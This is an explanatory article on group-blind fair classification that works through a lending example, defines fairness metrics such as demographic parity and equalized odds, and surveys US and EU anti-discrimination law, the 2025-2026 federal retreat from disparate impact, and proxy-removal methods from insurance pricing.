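# Fair classification without using protected attributes at prediction time

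## The problem: equal outcomes without looking at group membership

Fair classification is a branch of machine learning that deals with differences between groups in the outcomes of automated decisions about people, such as who gets a loan or a job interview. Some of its methods use each person's race, sex or other legally protected trait during training to bring the groups' outcomes closer together. The trained model then makes decisions about new people without using that trait as an input.

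The reason for training with the trait but deciding without it is largely legal. As Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2017) describe in *Fairness Constraints*, a lender's model that leaves out the trait can still pick up old discrimination from the past decisions in its training data, but using the trait when making decisions to even out the results is itself unequal treatment. This arrangement is an attempt to avoid both problems. Whether it succeeds depends a good deal on definitions, and several of the terms have different meanings in law and computer science.

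### Features, labels and thresholds

A classifier is a function that sorts cases into classes, here approve and reject. Its inputs are the features, $X$, which for a loan applicant might be income, repayment history and postcode. The label $Y$ is the outcome to predict, with $Y=1$ for someone who repays and $Y=0$ for someone who defaults. The classifier's decision is $\hat{Y}$, and $\hat{Y}=1$ means approval. Training uses past cases with known labels to find a function whose decisions fit those labels well. Prediction applies that function to new people, whose labels are not yet known.

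Most classifiers compute an estimate $\hat{p}(x)$ of the probability $P(Y=1 \mid X=x)$ and approve if it exceeds a threshold $t$. In lending, a higher threshold means fewer loans to people who will default but more refusals of people who would have repaid. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, point out that the best threshold depends on what the decision maker wants to maximise. For accuracy, it is 0.5.

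The protected attribute, $A$, is a trait such as race, sex or age on which the law restricts decisions. (Many papers say "sensitive attribute" and write $S$ or $Z$.) A proxy is a feature that carries information about $A$, such as a postcode or a surname. *Data Mining for Discrimination Discovery*, by Ruggieri, Pedreschi and Turini, gives an invented example. A program searches credit records that have no column for race and finds that 95% of the people in New York's neighbourhood 10451 are in the bad credit class. This alone is no evidence about race, but suppose census data show that 80% of the neighbourhood is black. Even if the 5% of residents outside the bad class were all black, they would make up only 5/80, or about 6%, of the black residents. At least about 94% of black residents are therefore in the bad class, compared with 25% of people in the city as a whole. An analyst can thus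 detect redlining, the refusal of credit to a neighbourhood whose residents mostly belong to one minority, without records of any individual's race.

### A lending example

Suppose 2,000 people apply for loans, 1,000 from group A (attribute $A = a$) and 1,000 from group B ($A = b$). The lender knows each applicant's credit record (strong, middling or weak) and whether they live in the north or south of the city.

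| Record | Chance of repaying | Group A, north | Group A, south | Group B, north | Group B, south |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0.9 | 400 | 100 | 40 | 160 |
| Middling | 0.6 | 240 | 60 | 60 | 240 |
| Weak | 0.4 | 160 | 40 | 100 | 400 |
| All | | 800 | 200 | 200 | 800 |

Group A has 500 strong, 300 middling and 200 weak records, and group B has 200, 300 and 500. The chance of repaying depends only on the record, so people with the same record are equally likely to repay, whatever their postcode or group.

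Postcode is nevertheless a good proxy for group membership. Within every record level, 80% of group A lives in the north and 80% of group B lives in the south, so guessing "A" for every northerner and "B" for every southerner would be right 80% of the time. The credit record is a weaker proxy, since 500 of the 700 applicants with strong records belong to group A and 500 of the 700 with weak records belong to group B. Unlike postcode, the credit record also predicts repayment.

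The lender has money for 1,300 loans and wants as many as possible repaid. There are exactly 1,300 strong and middling applicants, 700 strong and 600 middling, so the lender approves all of them and rejects everyone with a weak record. Any threshold from 0.4 up to just under 0.6 gives this result. On average, borrowers repay 990 of the loans and default on 310.

This rule doesn't use group membership, so two people with the same record get the same decision whatever group they belong to. It approves 800 people from group A (80%) and 500 from group B (50%).

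### Measures of disparity

Demographic parity, also known as statistical parity, is the requirement that both groups have the same rate of positive decisions:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=a) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=b).$$

The lender's rule plainly fails it. Since exact equality is rare, there are two common ways to measure how far off a classifier is. The parity gap is the difference between the rates,

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=a) - P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=b),$$

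which for the lender is 30 percentage points. (Some papers, *FairBED* (2026) among them, take the absolute value.) The p% rule uses the ratio instead, and requires the lower rate to be at least $p$% of the higher:

$$\min\left(\frac{P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=b)}{P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=a)},\ \frac{P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=a)}{P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=b)}\right) \ge \frac{p}{100}.$$

For the lender the ratio is 50/80, or 62.5%.

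The two measures can rank two classifiers differently. Approval rates of 10% and 5% have a gap of five points and a ratio of 50%. Rates of 95% and 90% have the same gap, but their ratio is almost 95%. The ratio also changes if one counts rejections instead of approvals. The lender rejects 20% of group A and 50% of group B, so the ratio of rejection rates is 20/50, or 40%.

The usual value of $p$ is 80. It comes from the hiring guidelines of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, EEOC (2024), which date from 1978 and which the commission may soon withdraw, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Under the guidelines, federal agencies generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. This is a rule of thumb. A smaller difference can still count if it is statistically and practically significant,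 and a larger one may not count if it is based on only a few applicants. Anti-discrimination statutes set no number, as Zafar and colleagues note. The guidelines concern employment, but computer scientists also use the 80% figure for loans and other decisions.

Demographic parity does not depend on the label $Y$, so an auditor can check it on people whose true outcomes nobody has recorded. *Fairness Meets Privacy* (2025) uses this to enforce parity with unlabelled data. The main objection to demographic parity also arises because it ignores the label. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) argue in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* that a lender could satisfy it by approving qualified people in one group and unqualified people in the other, as long as the percentages match. They also object that it can rule out a perfect classifier. In the lending example, 710 members of group A and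 560 members of group B would repay on average. A perfect classifier would approve exactly those people, giving a ratio of 56/71, or 79%, just short of the 80% rule.

Hardt and colleagues proposed two criteria that do take the label into account. Equal opportunity requires that people who would repay have the same chance of approval in both groups, which is to say that the true positive rates are equal:

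$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1, A=a) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=1, A=b).$$

Equalized odds adds the same condition for people who would default, so that the false positive rates are equal as well:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=y, A=a) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid Y=y, A=b) \quad \text{for } y = 0 \text{ and } y = 1.$$

A perfect classifier always satisfies both criteria, but the lender's rule satisfies neither. Of the 710 people in group A who would repay, 630 (89%) get a loan, compared with 360 of 560 (64%) in group B. The false positive rates are 59% for group A (170 of 290) and 32% for group B (140 of 440), so group A also gets more of the loans that go bad. The rule treats equal records equally, but creditworthy people in group B are much more likely to have weak records. In group B, 200 of the 560 do, compared with 80 of the 710 in group A. The record is a fair but coarse guide to repayment at each level, and its coarseness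 hurts group B more. *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (2025) lists accuracy parity alongside the criteria above, which requires the groups to have equal overall error rates. The lender's rule fails this too, since it is wrong about 25% of group A and 34% of group B.

The right criterion depends largely on how far the labels can be trusted. In *Fairness Beyond Disparate Treatment & Disparate Impact*, Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2017) argue that parity of outcomes suits cases such as recruiting, where the labels are often the decisions of earlier, possibly biased, managers and nobody can tell which decisions were right. Measuring error rates against such labels would reward a classifier for agreeing with the managers. When the correct labels are known, they prefer to compare error rates, because some of the difference in outcomes between groups may then have a legitimate explanation.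 Most work on group-blind classifiers has used demographic parity or the p% rule, and so has implicitly treated the labels as possibly biased.

### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

In US law, disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected attribute. It includes decisions that openly depend on the attribute and intentional discrimination through a proxy, such as the literacy tests for voters that Lipton and colleagues cite.

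A practice has a disparate impact if it is neutral on its face but disadvantages a protected group more than others without sufficient justification. Intent is not required, but unequal outcomes alone do not establish disparate impact, because an employer can defend a practice as a business necessity.

Computer scientists took over both phrases and gave them narrower meanings that a program can check. To keep the two apart, Lipton and colleagues use other names for the technical versions. Treatment parity holds when the classifier does not take the protected attribute as an input. In the notation of Zafar and colleagues, the attribute adds nothing once the features are known:

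$$P(\hat{Y} \mid X, A) = P(\hat{Y} \mid X).$$

Impact parity holds when outcomes are equal across groups, and in practice that means demographic parity or some value of the p% rule.

The technical terms are easily confused with the legal ones, and the resulting conclusions can be badly wrong. The lender's rule has treatment parity, but so would a rule that rejected everyone in the south, even if the lender had chosen it to keep group B out, which would be disparate treatment in the legal sense. Conversely, a ratio of 62.5% fails the technical test for impact at the usual level, but the lender could reply that credit records do predict repayment, and the legal question would then be whether that justification was good enough. A computer can verify treatment parity by checking a list of inputs, but no such check can settle either legal question.

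### From data mining to group-blind classifiers

Computer scientists came to the problem through data mining, the automatic search for patterns in large databases. Kamishima, Akaho and colleagues (2017), in *Model-based and actual independence for fairness-aware classification*, credit Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini (2008), in *Discrimination-aware data mining*, with the first proposal. Pedreschi and colleagues studied when if-then rules, such as those a bank might extract from its credit files, discriminate. They found that removing the discriminatory attributes is not enough to prevent discrimination when other background knowledge is available. The 10451 example comes from the longer version of that work.

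Calders and Verwer's *Three naive Bayes approaches for discrimination-free classification* (2010) moved from finding discrimination to building classifiers without it. Naive Bayes is a simple classifier that treats the features as independent of one another once the label is fixed. The best known of the three approaches trains one model for each group and then balances them. As Kamishima and colleagues explain, the algorithm measures the parity gap and, while the gap remains positive, adjusts the counts behind the models in small steps. If there are currently fewer approvals than in the training data, it shifts some weight in the disadvantaged group from rejection to approval. Otherwise, it shifts some weight in the advantaged group from approval to rejection. This keeps overall approvals roughly constant while the gap closes. Lipton and colleagues call the parity gap the Calders-Verwer gap.

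However, using a separate model for each group requires knowing an applicant's group to pick the model. The result is a group-aware classifier, one that takes the protected attribute as an input or applies a different threshold to each group. The method of Hardt and colleagues is also group-aware. It takes any existing score and sets a threshold for each group, sometimes with a random element, so that the error rates match. Such methods need $A$ both in training and at prediction, so they are useless to a lender who does not have the attribute or is not allowed to use it.

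In a harder version of the problem, the protected attribute is missing even from the training data. *Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm* (2025) tries to handle this case by training separate classifiers for groups that it forms without demographic data. It aims for each group to get better accuracy from its own classifier than from another group's, which is a different goal from parity.

The main subject here is the case in between, where $A$ is available in training only. Lipton and colleagues call a method of this kind a disparate learning process, and define it by what goes in and what comes out:

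$$\mathcal{X}^n \times \mathcal{Y}^n \times \mathcal{A}^n \to (\mathcal{X} \to \mathcal{Y}).$$

The training method takes the features, labels and protected attributes of $n$ people and returns a group-blind classifier, a function that makes decisions from features alone. The idea has been traced to Pedreschi and colleagues, who used the protected attribute to remove unacceptable rules. Most later versions use it in a fairness constraint, which limits some measure of disparity during training.

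In the lending example, the training file would have columns for record, postcode, repayment and group, but the finished classifier would receive only record and postcode. It could tell apart six kinds of applicant, with three possible records in each of two postcodes. Any change in the approval rates of groups A and B would have to come from approving more applicants of some kinds and fewer of others.

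## The legal and ethical case for group-blind decisions

If the lender could consider group membership, it could give groups A and B the same approval rate. It could make 650 of its 1,300 loans to each group, starting with the best records. In group A, the loans would go to all 500 people with strong records and half of the 300 with middling ones. In group B, they would go to everyone with a strong or middling record and to 150 of the 500 people with weak records. Borrowers would repay 960 loans on average, only 30 fewer than before. However, an applicant with a middling record would be certain to get a loan in group B but would have only an even chance in group A.

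US law forbids lenders to base credit decisions on race or sex. For decades, it has also exposed employers and lenders to claims over neutral rules that leave large gaps between groups. Training a classifier with the protected attribute but making decisions without it is one way to guard against both kinds of claim. Since 2025, the federal government has abandoned much of its own enforcement against neutral rules, which has changed the balance between the two risks.

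### The law against using the attribute

The most specific ban concerns employment tests. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits US employers from discriminating because of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. But in the 1980s the US Employment Service, which referred job seekers to employers, converted scores on an aptitude test into percentiles within each racial group. A black and a white candidate with the same reported score could have quite different raw scores. Congress ended this "race norming" in the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which made it unlawful to adjust scores on employment tests, use different cutoff scores or otherwise alter the results on the basis of any of the five traits. An employer who applied the method of Hardt and colleagues to a hiring test, with a separate threshold for each group, would be using different cutoff scores.

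The main statute in lending is the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA). According to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), Congress passed it in 1974 to stop discrimination by sex or marital status, and in 1976 added race, color, religion, national origin, age and some other grounds. The ban covers every aspect of a credit transaction. It has a few exceptions, including one for special credit programs that serve disadvantaged groups under conditions set by regulators. Credit scoring systems may also use age, as long as they do not count old age against an applicant. No general exception allows a lender to use race to even out approvals.

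The Supreme Court's decision in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) goes further, because the employer never gave anyone a different cutoff. New Haven, Connecticut, held promotion exams for firefighters. On the lieutenant exam, 58% of white candidates passed, compared with 32% of black candidates and 20% of Hispanic candidates. The black pass rate was about 54% of the white rate, far below the 80% rule of thumb. No black candidate scored high enough for immediate promotion to lieutenant or captain. The city feared a disparate impact suit and threw out everyone's results. White and Hispanic firefighters who had done well then sued.

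The firefighters won by five votes to four. The majority held that the city had acted because of race, and that an employer may do so to avoid disparate impact liability only if it has a strong basis in evidence for believing it would otherwise be liable. A large gap in pass rates was not enough, since the city might have been able to defend the exam as relevant to the job. Discarding the exam was neutral in form, but the city's reason for doing it made it discriminatory. This is awkward for designers of classifiers, because someone who retrains a model to close a racial gap may have a similar reason.

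EU law bars insurers from using sex to set an individual's premium, even if they have excellent evidence that, for example, young men have more car accidents than young women. A 2004 directive required insurers to charge men and women equal premiums, but let member states exempt insurers who had actuarial evidence that sex affected the risk. In *Test-Achats* (2011), a case brought by a Belgian consumer organisation, the EU's Court of Justice struck down the exemption with effect from December 2012.

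### The law against unequal outcomes

The disparate impact doctrine comes from *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). Duke Power required a high school diploma or a passing score on a general intelligence test for certain jobs. The lower courts had found no intentional discrimination, but the requirements disproportionately excluded black applicants and employees, and neither was significantly related to job performance. The Supreme Court ruled that Title VII prohibited the requirements even so.

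Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII in 1991, in the same act that banned race norming. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) sets out the three steps that a claim now follows:

1. The person suing must identify a particular employment practice and show that it causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer must show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
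3. If the employer succeeds, the person suing can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an alternative with less impact. The Office reads this as requiring an equally effective alternative.

The last step gives employers a legal reason to look for fairer models. If a group-blind classifier predicts as well as the current one and leaves a smaller gap, it may be the alternative a court would expect the employer to adopt. It would also avoid the group-specific cutoffs that Congress banned. But such a classifier does not always exist. In the lending example, any other way of making 1,300 loans would lead to fewer repayments, so under a test like this the lender could argue that no equally effective alternative was available.

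In *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015), the Supreme Court extended disparate impact doctrine to the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages as well as sales and rentals. The Court read antidiscrimination statutes as allowing such claims when their text refers to the consequences of actions and allowing the claims fits the statute's purpose. It also kept the requirement that plaintiffs trace the disparity to a particular policy.

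The EU's counterpart is the ban on indirect discrimination. Under its race equality directive of 2000, a neutral provision, criterion or practice is unlawful if it would put people of a particular racial or ethnic origin at a particular disadvantage, unless it has a legitimate aim and the means are appropriate and necessary. EU law has no 80% rule. If a lender's use of postcodes would cause such a disadvantage, the lender would have to show that it served a legitimate purpose that could not be achieved in a less harmful way.

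### The federal retreat

In April 2025 President Trump issued Executive Order 14281, which made it US policy to eliminate disparate impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible." The order also directed agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority, according to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026). An executive order cannot repeal a statute, but agencies can change their regulations and stop bringing cases.

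The most important change for lenders is a CFPB final rule, published on 22 April 2026, that removes the "effects test" from Regulation B, which implements ECOA. Regulation B had recognised the test since 1977. It let applicants and regulators challenge neutral lending policies, including factors in credit scoring systems, for disparate impact. The new rule takes effect on 21 July and provides that ECOA does not recognise the test.

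The dispute over the rule is mainly about whether ECOA allows disparate impact claims, a question the Supreme Court has never decided. The CFPB argues that ECOA prohibits discrimination "on the basis of" certain traits and lacks the language about effects that the Court found in Title VII and the Fair Housing Act. Earlier regulators had relied on congressional committee reports, which in the Bureau's view cannot make up for the missing text. Opponents answered that Congress knew about *Griggs* when it expanded ECOA in 1976, and that a Senate report from that year cited the case as a guide. They also pointed to ECOA's provision on punitive damages, which requires courts to consider whether a violation was intentional and so implies that some are not. Commenters on both sides agreed that the Ninth Circuit had held that ECOA allows disparate impact claims, but supporters of the rule noted that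 most other federal appeals courts had only assumed it.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau worries that lenders who fear disparate impact claims will consider protected traits when they develop their policies, contrary to the purpose of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA). Opponents of the Bureau's proposed rule complained that it gave no examples. Training a model with a fairness constraint is arguably one, though opponents could reply that the finished model treats equal applicants equally. The rule leaves ECOA's ban on disparate treatment in place, and supporters said the ban still covers a lender who intentionally uses a proxy.

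Two lawsuits now challenge the rule (Law360, *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*). In the later one, filed on 29 October 2026 in federal court in Massachusetts, the National Urban League and an association of community development corporations seek to overturn the removal of the effects test, the narrowing of the ban on discouraging people from applying for credit, and the restrictions on special credit programs. The National Consumer Law Center, which is helping to represent them, announced the suit in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026).

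Other agencies have moved in the same direction. Berry (2026) reports in *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* that the Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing disparate impact claims in August 2026. In December 2025, the Justice Department had rescinded parts of its regulations under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which bans discrimination in programs that receive federal money. Since July 2026, the Education Department has treated a school policy that disproportionately harms one group as discriminatory only if the discrimination is intentional, according to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026).

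Disparate impact doctrine faces a more fundamental challenge in employment. On 9 June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, told the EEOC that its hiring guidelines, the source of the 80% rule, are unconstitutional. The office argues that liability for effects alone pushes employers to make race-based decisions, and cites *Ricci* as an example. The office would keep disparate impact only as a way to detect likely intentional discrimination. Employers would only have to show that a practice rationally served a valid business purpose, and aptitude tests and background checks would count as job-related unless someone showed otherwise. The opinion also treats race-neutral actions as intentional discrimination if their purpose is to change the racial balance, which could threaten group-blind training.

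The EEOC has planned to rescind its part of the guidelines. When the National Law Review reported on the plan, the agency had not yet issued the rule but expected to take final action in November 2026, with effect from January 2027. The federal government's personnel office has already removed references to the guidelines from its hiring regulations, according to the law firm NT Lakis in *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations*. Agencies must still use job-related selection procedures.

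### What remains in force

Title VII still contains the three-step test, and only Congress can remove it. The June opinion binds only the EEOC, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*, and is neither a court ruling nor a change in the statute. Workers can still sue employers themselves, including under state law, as National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) points out. A court could find the Office's constitutional argument persuasive but need not follow it.

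Disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act are similarly secure for now, because they rest on the Supreme Court's interpretation of the act in *Inclusive Communities*, which a federal agency cannot undo by changing its regulations. A mortgage lender therefore still has to worry about the effects of its model, even if it no longer expects a federal regulator to bring a case. One industry commenter on the CFPB's rule agreed that the Fair Housing Act and state laws would substantially limit the rule's impact. Another expected no material change in how banks organise their fair lending compliance.

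Title VI offers much less protection against disparate impact. Private individuals have been unable to sue under its disparate-impact regulations since the Supreme Court decided *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), and once an agency removes its regulation, little is left for anyone to enforce.

Many states have their own antidiscrimination laws, and some are enforcing them more actively. In September 2026 the attorneys general of fourteen states, including California, New York and Massachusetts, published *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*. They maintain that disparate impact protections are constitutional and that neither the president nor federal agencies can rewrite statutes. The guidance creates no new obligations, but the states use it to tell companies that they intend to keep bringing cases. According to the National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA, 2026), the guidance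 covers lending, housing, employment, education and healthcare.

New Jersey went further in December 2025, when its civil rights agency adopted detailed regulations on disparate impact under the state's Law Against Discrimination. The regulations apply to employment, housing and lending, among other areas, and cover automated decision tools.

Massachusetts has already applied its law to a lender's models. In July 2025 the state's attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest Operations, a student loan company. One of Earnest's models had used the average loan default rate at an applicant's college. The attorney general alleged that this disadvantaged black and Hispanic applicants, and the settlement required the company to test its models for unfair outcomes. A college's default rate can be a proxy for race, but it may also help predict repayment, so it is harder to decide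 whether to remove it.

Federal agencies have become much more hostile to any use of race, but a plaintiff in Massachusetts can still sue over a model that ignores race. A nationwide lender therefore still has reason to reduce racial gaps in its approvals, though the method it chooses now carries more risk.

### Arguments for blindness

The main moral argument for blindness is that people deserve to be judged as individuals. In *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978), the department made its female employees pay almost 15% more than men into the pension fund because women live longer on average. But many women die younger than the average man, and these women were paying more for a benefit they would never receive. The Supreme Court held that Title VII protects each woman as an individual, so even a true generalisation about women could not justify the higher charge.

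But every classifier relies on generalisations. In the lending example, 40% of people with weak records would repay, and the lender rejects them because the other 60% would not. If this is acceptable and charging women more is not, the reason must be something about sex and race in particular. One possible reason is that people can improve their credit records but cannot reasonably change their race. Another is that employers, lenders and governments have a long history of using race and sex to exclude people. Both reasons have some force, but they do not settle every case, since people cannot change their age either, and few object to life insurers charging older customers more.

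Blindness also guards against abuse. If a lender may use race as an input, outsiders have to find out whether it does so to correct for past bias or to exploit people with few alternatives. A ban on the input is much easier to enforce. A lender with bad intentions can still use proxies for race, but the ban removes the most direct way to discriminate.

Separate thresholds may also cause resentment, because a rejected applicant from group A could point to someone in group B who had the same record and got the loan. Chief Justice John Roberts stated the principle behind this objection in a 2007 case about school assignments, writing that the way to end racial discrimination is to stop discriminating by race. How much resentment a policy causes is an empirical question, though. People in group B may resent a blind rule just as much if it rejects half of them and they believe past discrimination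 caused their weak records.

### Arguments against blindness

If past discrimination caused those weak records, the lender's blind rule prolongs the effects of that discrimination. People in group B get fewer loans, so they have fewer chances to buy a home, start a business or build a better record. Justice Harry Blackmun argued more generally in *Bakke*, a 1978 case on university admissions, that the country would have to take account of race in order to get beyond racism. On this view, the main wrong in discrimination is that it keeps a group in an inferior position, and a policy that ignores race can also do this.

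Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2012) make a more technical argument in *Fairness Through Awareness*. They start from the idea that a fair classifier should treat similar people similarly. Suppose that $d(x,y)$ measures how different two people are for the task at hand, and that $M(x)$ gives person $x$'s chances of each possible decision. Dwork and colleagues then require, for every pair of people,

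$$D(M(x), M(y)) \le d(x,y),$$

where $D$ measures how different the two sets of chances are. Two applicants who are nearly the same must have nearly the same chance of a loan.

Working out who is similar may require knowing which group people belong to. Dwork and colleagues imagine a minority whose most talented students go into science and engineering and whose less talented students go into finance, while the majority does the reverse. An employer that looks for talent by recruiting finance students will then pick the wrong people from the minority, but one that knows each applicant's group can interpret the degree accordingly. The proposal's weak point is that somebody has to supply the measure $d$, and people who disagree about whether a decision is fair will often disagree about which applicants are similar.

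In *Algorithmic Fairness*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2018) recommend making the best possible prediction with all available information, including race, and then choosing different thresholds for different groups if society wants more equal outcomes. An inaccurate prediction does not help a disadvantaged group, because it leads the decision maker to choose the wrong members. They tested this on data about American students, predicting college performance as an admissions office might. A predictor that ignored race ranked many black students in the wrong order, and adding race made it possible to admit a class that was better prepared and more diverse.

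This is strong evidence that blindness can have a downside, at least when the same features mean different things in different groups. In the lending example they mean the same thing, so knowing an applicant's group would not improve the predictions. Kleinberg and colleagues' proposal also depends on using different thresholds for different groups, which Title VII bans for employment tests. The Supreme Court largely ruled out the application they studied, race-conscious college admissions, in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023).

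Ignoring sex in criminal risk scores can hurt women. Courts in many parts of the US use these scores to help decide which defendants to release before trial. Women generally reoffend less often than men with similar criminal records, so a score that ignores sex tends to overstate women's risk. Even with the same cutoff for everyone, judges who follow the score will detain some women who are less dangerous than men they release. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), a sentencing case, the Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted the use of sex in a risk score because it made the score more accurate.

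### What the public thinks

In *Breaking Taboos in Fair Machine Learning*, Nyarko, Goel and Sommers (2021) studied how firmly people believe in group-blind decisions. They ran randomised experiments that asked members of the public, computer scientists and practising lawyers whether an algorithm that estimates defendants' pretrial risk should consider race or sex. Some participants first read a short passage explaining that ignoring the trait could lead to the detention of more black defendants, or more women.

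Most people initially opposed using either trait. Support rose substantially among those who had read the passage. The effect was similar in all three populations, even though lawyers and computer scientists might be expected to have more settled opinions. Nyarko and colleagues conclude that many people favour blindness because they assume it helps disadvantaged groups, not because they hold it as an absolute principle.

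The result fits the case against blindness better than the case for it, but one short passage is a limited test. The passage described a harm that blindness can cause without giving equal space to the arguments about abuse or resentment, so people who heard both sides might change their minds less. The experiments also concerned algorithms that use race or sex when they assess a defendant, and people could well feel differently about a lender that uses the attribute only in training.

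## Why deleting the attribute does not equalise outcomes

The simplest way to build a group-blind classifier is to delete the column for the protected attribute and train as usual. Computer scientists call this fairness through unawareness. The lender's rule doesn't use the protected attribute, yet it approves 80% of group A and 50% of group B. A gap like this can have three causes, which often occur together.

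Groups may differ in features that predict the label. The lender's 30-point gap is due entirely to group A's better credit records.

The labels may also be biased. Suppose the lender has no repayment data and trains on the decisions of its former loan officers, who approved everyone with a strong record and rejected everyone with a weak one. Among people with middling records, they approved those in group A and rejected those in group B. The officers therefore approved 80% of group A but 20% of group B. A model that copied them perfectly would look very accurate and repeat their discrimination.

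Finally, proxies can stand in for the deleted attribute. A model trained only on credit records cannot reproduce the officers' decisions exactly. The officers approved half of the applicants with middling records, but the records don't show which half, so the model has to approve all of them or none. Either way, the gap in approval rates between the groups is 30 points. The officers approved 80% of middling applicants in the north and 20% in the south, so a model that also uses postcodes will approve those in the north and reject those in the south. This gives approval rates of 74% for group A and 26% for group B, a gap of 48 points, although group was never an input.

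### Omitted-variable bias

Proxies can matter even when the labels are accurate, provided that the deleted attribute itself helps to predict the label. Statisticians call the effect omitted-variable bias. It is easiest to see in a linear model with one feature. Let $A$ be 1 for group A and 0 for group B, and suppose that the expected outcome is

$$E[Y \mid X, A] = k + bX + cA.$$

Suppose also that the best linear guess at $A$ from $X$ is $m + dX$. If the column for $A$ is missing, the regression in effect puts this guess in its place and arrives at

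$$(k + cm) + (b + cd)X.$$

Deleting $A$ changes the weight on $X$ from $b$ to $b + cd$. Here $c$ is the difference that group membership makes to the outcome among people with the same $X$, and $d$ measures how strongly $X$ predicts group membership. If either is zero, the weight does not change. With several features, the weight changes on each one that helps to predict $A$ when the others are already included.

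In the original lending example, $c$ is zero, which is why the lender can ignore postcode. Suppose instead that, among people with middling records, 70% of group A and 50% of group B would repay, and that postcode makes no difference within either group. Let $X$ be 1 in the north and 0 in the south. A regression that includes group membership finds $b = 0$ and $c = 0.2$. Group A makes up 80% of the northerners with middling records and 20% of the southerners, so $d = 0.6$. A regression without the group column gives living in the north a weight of $0.2 \times 0.6 = 0.12$. It predicts that 66% of these northerners and 54% of these southerners will repay.

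These predictions are correct on average for each postcode, so more data or better training would not remove the effect. The model is as accurate as it can be without $A$ because it uses postcode as partial information about group membership.

An auditor can detect the shift by running the regression with and without $A$ and comparing the weights. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) recommends this test for insurers and argues that it fits the rules of New York's insurance regulator, which require insurers to show that their variables do not serve as unlawful proxies. The test needs data on group membership, which companies often have to guess from surnames and addresses.

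### Pope and Sydnor's remedy

The same regression suggests a way to remove the effect. Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, estimate the model with $A$ included and then make every prediction with $A$ set to its average, $\bar{A}$:

$$\hat{y}(x) = k + bx + c\bar{A}.$$

The last term is the same for everyone, so the finished model does not need anyone's group as an input, and $X$ gets its proper weight of $b$. In the example, $\bar{A}$ is 0.5, so everyone with a middling record gets a prediction of $0.5 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.6$, whether they live in the north or the south. Because the method uses $A$ only in training, it is a disparate learning process in Lipton and colleagues' sense.

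Insurance researchers have extended the idea beyond linear models. *A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices* (2022) starts from the price that an insurer would charge if it simply left $A$ out:

$$E[Y \mid X = x] = \sum_{a} E[Y \mid X = x, A = a]\, P(A = a \mid X = x).$$

This is an average over the groups a customer might belong to, and the last factor is effectively a guess at the customer's group. The discrimination-free price replaces that factor with $P(A = a)$, which is the same for every customer. An insurer can also choose other weights, for example to keep total premiums matched to expected claims.

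The remedy predicts better than banning every contentious feature, because it keeps the information those features carry about differences within a group. It loses some accuracy compared with deleting only $A$, because it no longer implicitly guesses $A$ from the other features. The legal scholars Prince and Schwarcz list a requirement to use models of this general kind among possible responses to proxy discrimination.

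Yang and Dobbie, in *Equal Protection Under Algorithms*, tested two related methods on New York City's pretrial system. One removes proxy effects, the part of each input's effect that comes from its correlation with race. *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (2025) explains that the other estimates each input's effect within a group that the analyst assumes the system has treated fairly. Nearly all the commonly used algorithms had substantial proxy effects that disadvantaged Black defendants, and both methods substantially reduced the number of Black defendants detained.

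However, the remedy does not produce demographic parity. The groups' average predictions still differ by $b$ times the difference in their average $X$. In the example, everyone with a middling record gets a prediction of 0.6, as they did originally, so the lender again approves 80% of group A and 50% of group B. The remedy can also widen a gap. If group B repaid more often than group A at the same record, a model without $A$ would raise southerners' predictions, and the remedy would remove that increase.

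Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022), in *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing*, treat avoiding proxy discrimination and achieving equality between groups as different goals, and doubt that the second suits insurance. One reason for doubt is that equal average premiums make lower-risk customers subsidise higher-risk ones when groups differ in risk, as *Fairness-Aware Insurance Pricing* (2025) points out. Some countries want that subsidy. Ireland, for example, requires private health insurers to charge the same premium for a given plan whatever the customer's health.

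### Measuring proxies

To measure how much a set of features $X$ reveals about $A$, researchers usually train a second model to predict $A$ from $X$. A common score is the AUC, the probability that this model ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation of the groups gives 1. In the lending example, the AUC is 0.80 for postcode alone, about 0.70 for the credit record alone, and 0.86 for both together.

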